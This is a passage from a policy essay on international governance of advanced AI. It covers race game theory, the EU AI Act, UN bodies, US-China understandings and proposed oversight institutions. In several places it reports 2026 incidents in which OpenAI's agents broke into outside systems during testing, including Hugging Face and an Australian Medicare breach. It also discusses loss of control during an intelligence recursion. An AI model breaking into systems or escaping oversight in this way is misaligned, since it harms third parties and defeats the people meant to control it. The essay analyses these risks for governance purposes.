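Other RAND researchers would rely less on sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack early. In the earlier calculation, it has less to lose, so its threshold for attacking is higher. But the rideout strategy conflicts with MAIM's advice to leave AI projects somewhat exposed, and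 a rival might see the extra protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Experts also disagree about whether more time would help. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed leads companies to neglect safety and security. Openness would help on either view, but speed would also leave governments less time to check an alarm before acting on it.

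### A danger to the country that builds it

Superintelligent AI might act against its developer as well as its developer's enemies, whereas a nuclear bomb can kill people in its owner's country by accident but does not choose its targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control is especially likely during an intelligence recursion, when people would let AI systems design their successors with wide freedom and very little supervision. They add that even allies of the country running the recursion would have reason to object.

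Nuclear winter is the nearest parallel to losing control of an AI system, because a country that launched a large nuclear attack might starve its own people. But nuclear winter would begin only after somebody used the weapons, whereas a company could lose control of an AI system while building it, before any government had decided to use it.

This common danger could change what each government wants. Suppose sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, a rival's sole control is worth −100, and loss of control is worth −1,000 to both. If both countries race and keep control, each has an even chance of winning. For simplicity, assume that the chance of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do. The average results for one country are then:

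| What the countries do | 2% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +78 | −120 |
| Both race | −20 | −200 |
| It stops and the rival races | −118 | −280 |

At 2 per cent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped, so they would need an agreement with strong enforcement. At 20 per cent, a country prefers to stop if it is confident that its rival will stop too. The change comes at about 9 per cent. Above that, governments mainly need reassurance, which inspection might provide without a common authority to punish cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses much fuller game models and also finds that shared dangers, including misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intend, could create conditions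 for cooperation.

But both governments have to believe in the danger. If American leaders put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent and Chinese leaders at 2 per cent, or the other way round, the sceptical government will still want to race. The worried one will then race too, because by these figures stopping alone would leave it worse off, or it might attack the sceptic's project to protect itself from the accident it fears.

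Specialists disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control could plausibly result from a recursion. Mueller thinks that AI is unlikely to seize weapons and start a war by itself, at least in the near term, and that people can prevent it. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems will threaten security by acting on their own. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, make some loss of control harder to dismiss, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. Leaders who want to race can therefore find respectable reasons to adopt a low estimate of the risk.

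Rival countries may find it hard to start cooperating by sharing safety research, even though each benefits if the other's AI stays under control. Hatz reports Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same may be true of methods for controlling advanced AI.

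Better safety could encourage racing. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and others in which spending on safety can raise the total risk, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner. In the earlier example, if safety research cut the chance of losing control from 12 per cent to 6 per cent, the value of racing alone would rise from −32 to +34. A country that had been willing to stop might then start again, and a race with a 6 per cent chance of disaster is worse than no race.

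The superpowers found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but Boudreaux and others, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the two sides agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. These researchers think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The risk of losing control of AI might give them one, but governments would have to recognize that risk before a disaster happened.

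Fearon sees a better prospect for cooperation in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up the lead in AI or believe that machines will escape human control. This would still be hard, because the same research can produce medicines and both governments will want their scientists to have access to it.

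## How much authority over AI governments have shared

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for a ban that every country could support on using AI to develop biological weapons, which is close to what Fearon had in mind. He also wanted systems through which states could assess one another's frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Neither exists yet, and most of what governments have agreed on AI commits them only to talk. The main exception is the European Union, where a common body can investigate AI companies and take their models off the market without first asking each member government.

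### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. National authorities enforce most of its rules on AI products, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, is in sole charge of the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses this risk. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would occupy 145,000 chips for 100 days, is 50 times that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is well below the threshold, but the Commission can add a smaller model if it finds that the model is just as capable.

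Once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer must also test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the Commission examine a model itself or appoint outside experts, through an online connection or by reading source code. Under Article 93 it can tell a company to fix a problem with a model, restrict its availability or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break these rules or refuse access. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion.

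These decisions are binding, which puts them at level 4. If the Commission withdrew a French company's model, the company could appeal to the EU's court, but the French government could not veto the decision. Most members gave up little power that they could have used alone. Estonia by itself would have had no real hope of making OpenAI hand over source code, but the EU has more leverage because few companies want to lose a market of about 450 million people. France had more to lose, because it is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models like Mistral's, but they later gave way.

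All EU members kept their armed forces and intelligence services out of the AI Act. Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops it. A defence ministry or its private contractor can therefore train a model of any size for these purposes without telling the Commission, much as Euratom's members can keep military plutonium outside Euratom's safeguards.

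The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Biometric Update points out that the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, before they reached customers. The notification rule might give the Commission early warning of such a model, but the Commission's strongest power is to keep the model out of Europe. It cannot stop an American company from training the model in Texas, and it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

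The EU's AI Act is weaker evidence than it first seems that dangerous technology moves authority above the nation-state. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly as a product-safety law for the single market, and the first version had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fear of powerful AI therefore enlarged a transfer of authority that was already under way. The EU also already had a common court and parliament, and the United States and China share no such institutions.

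### A panel and a dialogue at the UN

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all governments. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can give orders, so they belong at level 1.

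They are still useful to countries that have few experts of their own. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. The panel called the break-in at Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. But the panel has no right to question OpenAI's staff or see the company's records, and depends on what companies and outside researchers disclose.

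Even a resolution supporting the two bodies split the UN. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports put the abstentions at 42. The Russian news agency TASS said China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States and the EU objected. The draft left out military uses but warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI, and called for poorer countries to have more access to it, according to the Russian news site CNews. Western governments may have voted against those passages or against Russia, rather than against the panel. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

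The Security Council is the one UN body that could order states to act. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for limits and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain great powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. Either country could veto any Council order, so China risks little by supporting limits as long as the United States is certain to refuse them.

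### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China have agreed more with each other than these speeches suggest. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

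A 1971 nuclear agreement shows what the missing part might look like. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for which incidents require notification. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington should have called Beijing in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American-based company that developers in both countries use. Even without such a rule, a channel lets a frightened government ask what is happening, which could matter a good deal in the situations that worry MAIM's critics. But each government still decides whether to use the channel and whether to tell the truth.

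The two presidents met again in China in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so Bessent's description is the only public account of it.

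In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is less well documented. "Involved" is also a weak standard, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target a machine selects is involved, though the machine may in effect be choosing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

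Neither government can check whether the other keeps to the understanding, because satellites can count missile launchers but cannot show whether a person or a program picked a target. The understanding therefore falls short of level 2. It would be more useful if both armies wrote it into their rules, because officers would then have grounds to refuse a fully automatic system. Nobody has shown publicly that either army has done so.

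### The call led by Finland and Norway

Smaller powers have asked for more than consultation. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

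Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the declaration, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Many news reports mistakenly said that 22 countries had signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By November more than 30 countries supported the declaration, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook.

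The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Neither was Russia, so the call began without any permanent member of the UN Security Council. This is a step back from November 2023, when the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. That declaration called for less, which probably made it easier to sign.

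The declaration leaves nearly everything about the institution open. Agreeing to "explore" it doesn't oblige anyone to create it, and convening states is only consultation. "Enable verification" could mean inspectors in data centres, at level 3, or a library of testing methods that each country applies to its own companies. The declaration also doesn't say which thresholds would trigger a meeting. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 27 countries and the EU were discussing criteria for severe AI risks in 2024, but more than two years later leaders still had no agreed thresholds to cite.

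Some of this vagueness was deliberate. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb also preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the institution merely for being a UN body, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped the G7 and G20, smaller groups of major economies, would take up the subject. The declaration also did not call outright for slower AI development. A stricter text would have had fewer signatures, and the governments that did not sign would still have had no reason to.

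Two critics disagreed with the signatories' approach. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous research and bar any company that fails basic safety requirements from its market.

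Governments of large markets could do much of this without an international body, and the EU has already given itself some of the powers. Kenya or Barbados could pass the same laws, but a company might stop selling there. Barring a company from its market also doesn't protect a country from agents that reach its computers over the internet, as Australia discovered. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need other countries' cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). But Spielkamp is right about the delay, and governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate.

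### Guterres's deadline and the American refusal

At the summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

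Guterres was asking for less authority than the word "oversight" suggests. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the summit sought common principles that countries could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports him saying that he did not assume one approach would suit everyone. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly sought money to build up AI skills and institutions in poorer countries. A UN envoy told the meeting that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Governments without the ability to test AI models would gain little from a right to inspect them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so any further progress depends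 on his successor.

A few days earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed watching. His government's actions suggest that it objects more to sharing control of AI than to controlling it. In June it had sent a letter barring foreigners from two Anthropic models, and it requires licenses to export chips.

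While that shutdown was still in force, the G7 leaders met in France and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. The allies were seeking permission from Washington, which could still withdraw it under such a scheme. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has suggested using buyers' power instead, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market. By November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed the call. This requirement would imitate the EU's method without its common executive, so each government would still decide whether to turn a company away.

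### What the proposed institutions could do

People who agree that the world needs a new AI institution often want quite different powers for it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Level of shared authority | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency, on the IAEA model | Check companies and data centres against agreed limits | 3, or 4 if it could also restrict a model's release | Their own companies, and in most versions the right to withdraw |
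| Standards body, on the civil aviation model | Write common technical rules for testing and reporting | 1 for advice, or 3 if it also audited national regulators | Enforcement, and often the right to depart from a rule |
| Joint laboratory | Train advanced models for its members | 5 if nobody else could train them, otherwise only a shared project | Their own laboratories, unless the joint one had a monopoly |
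| Treaty ban | Forbid certain uses or abilities | 2 if rivals could check it themselves, 3 or 4 with inspectors and a binding council | Everything outside the ban |

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". Restricting deployment would go beyond the IAEA's powers. An AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly could report that a company had trained a forbidden model, but would have to leave the response to others.

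Regroup Playbook prefers the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model. ICAO grew out of a conference in Chicago in 1944. Britain feared that American airlines would dominate air travel, so it wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The United States wanted open competition. They never settled the dispute, and governments still trade landing rights in separate deals. But technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather," said Fiorello La Guardia, New York's mayor and an American delegate. ICAO now maintains 19 sets of standards, which national regulators put into effect.

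This would suit AI because governments could agree on how to test a model or classify an incident while still arguing about chip exports. Regroup Playbook also points out that aviation separates accident investigation from legal blame, so pilots and airlines can report mistakes without those reports being used against them in court, though regulators can still punish gross negligence. Under such a system, OpenAI might have told Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

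ICAO has little power to punish a state, and a state that cannot follow one of its standards may notify the others that it will do something else. The system works largely because airlines need permission to land, so countries can refuse aircraft from a country with poor safety inspections. Open-weight models can cross borders without permission, and so can agents looking for a way into a government website. Weather was also an easy subject for cooperation because no airline gained from storms, whereas AI that finds weaknesses in software is useful to every intelligence service. The aviation model is therefore promising for commercial products and incident reports, but much less so for abilities that rivals want for themselves.

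On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification, according to Biometric Update. He would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports because, he said, countries do not trust one another. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Nobody has settled whether the convention would have its own enforcement powers.

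A framework convention states general aims and leaves firm obligations for later agreements. Sometimes these follow quickly, as when governments signed a vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage it, in 1987. The protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for every member, including those that voted against, which is level 4. But a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes, whereas a government that fears falling behind in advanced AI has no substitute for it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. It excludes national defence and leaves each country considerable freedom in how to apply it to private companies.

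A joint laboratory could be the weakest or the strongest of the four proposals, depending on whether it has authority over research elsewhere. CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets its members share machines that none could easily afford alone, but it has no authority over other physicists. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational AI consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced models. This would revive the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and face the same difficulty, since the leading countries would have to give up their own projects first. Governments have barely begun work on even a laboratory like CERN. In a joint statement published by the Norwegian government (2026), Canada and Norway committed only to exploring collaboration on frontier models and access to computing power.

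In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Their campaign for a treaty ban, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks governments to prohibit specific uses and behaviours and enforce the prohibitions. It cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The biological weapons treaty is an awkward precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a vast secret programme. The UN's 2005 declaration on cloning is not binding. A ban can still make a practice disreputable and give governments grounds for sanctions. But a ban on anything a rival badly wants needs the kind of inspection that MIRI's draft agreement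 spells out, and governments have not started to negotiate such inspections.

### Whether there has been enough time

Political pressure for shared control has grown. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate of 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But speeches are only weak evidence that governments are willing to give up authority. Outside the EU, no government has agreed to let a shared body inspect its frontier AI developers or overrule its decisions about them. The meetings have produced an expert panel, a telephone line of uncertain use and a number of declarations.

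Governments have moved even more slowly on military AI. Aguirre's institute reported that in September, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York asked states to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in November. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported that the UN had postponed its discussion of regulating AI weapons to 2028.

Supporters of a new institution can reply that nuclear institutions took a long time too. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force thirteen years after that. ChatGPT was four years old in November 2026. In 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan had failed, the Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb, and hardly anyone could have predicted that inspectors would one day work in more than a hundred countries. The EU had binding rules for general-purpose AI less than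 two years after ChatGPT appeared. Four years of meetings therefore don't show that stronger institutions are impossible.

But they may arrive too late to do the same job. Starting twelve years late did little to make the IAEA inspectors' work harder, because a bomb still needed about as much plutonium as before. If AI training keeps getting more efficient, even a four-year delay could leave inspectors searching for thousands of ordinary sites instead of a few huge ones. Delay did harm in the nuclear case too, since five countries had tested weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

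The United States has also been less supportive of an international institution for AI than it was of one for nuclear technology. Whatever their motives, Truman and Eisenhower backed the idea, and the Soviet Union eventually joined the IAEA. Trump's government rejects such an institution for AI in principle. The American position changed between Bletchley Park and Shenzhen, and it could change again with another president or after a serious accident. An institution that depended on American support would then have to survive any later reversal.

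The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Governments that want a framework convention could use the plenary to press for negotiations. But the Assembly can only recommend an AI treaty, and each government would decide whether to join.
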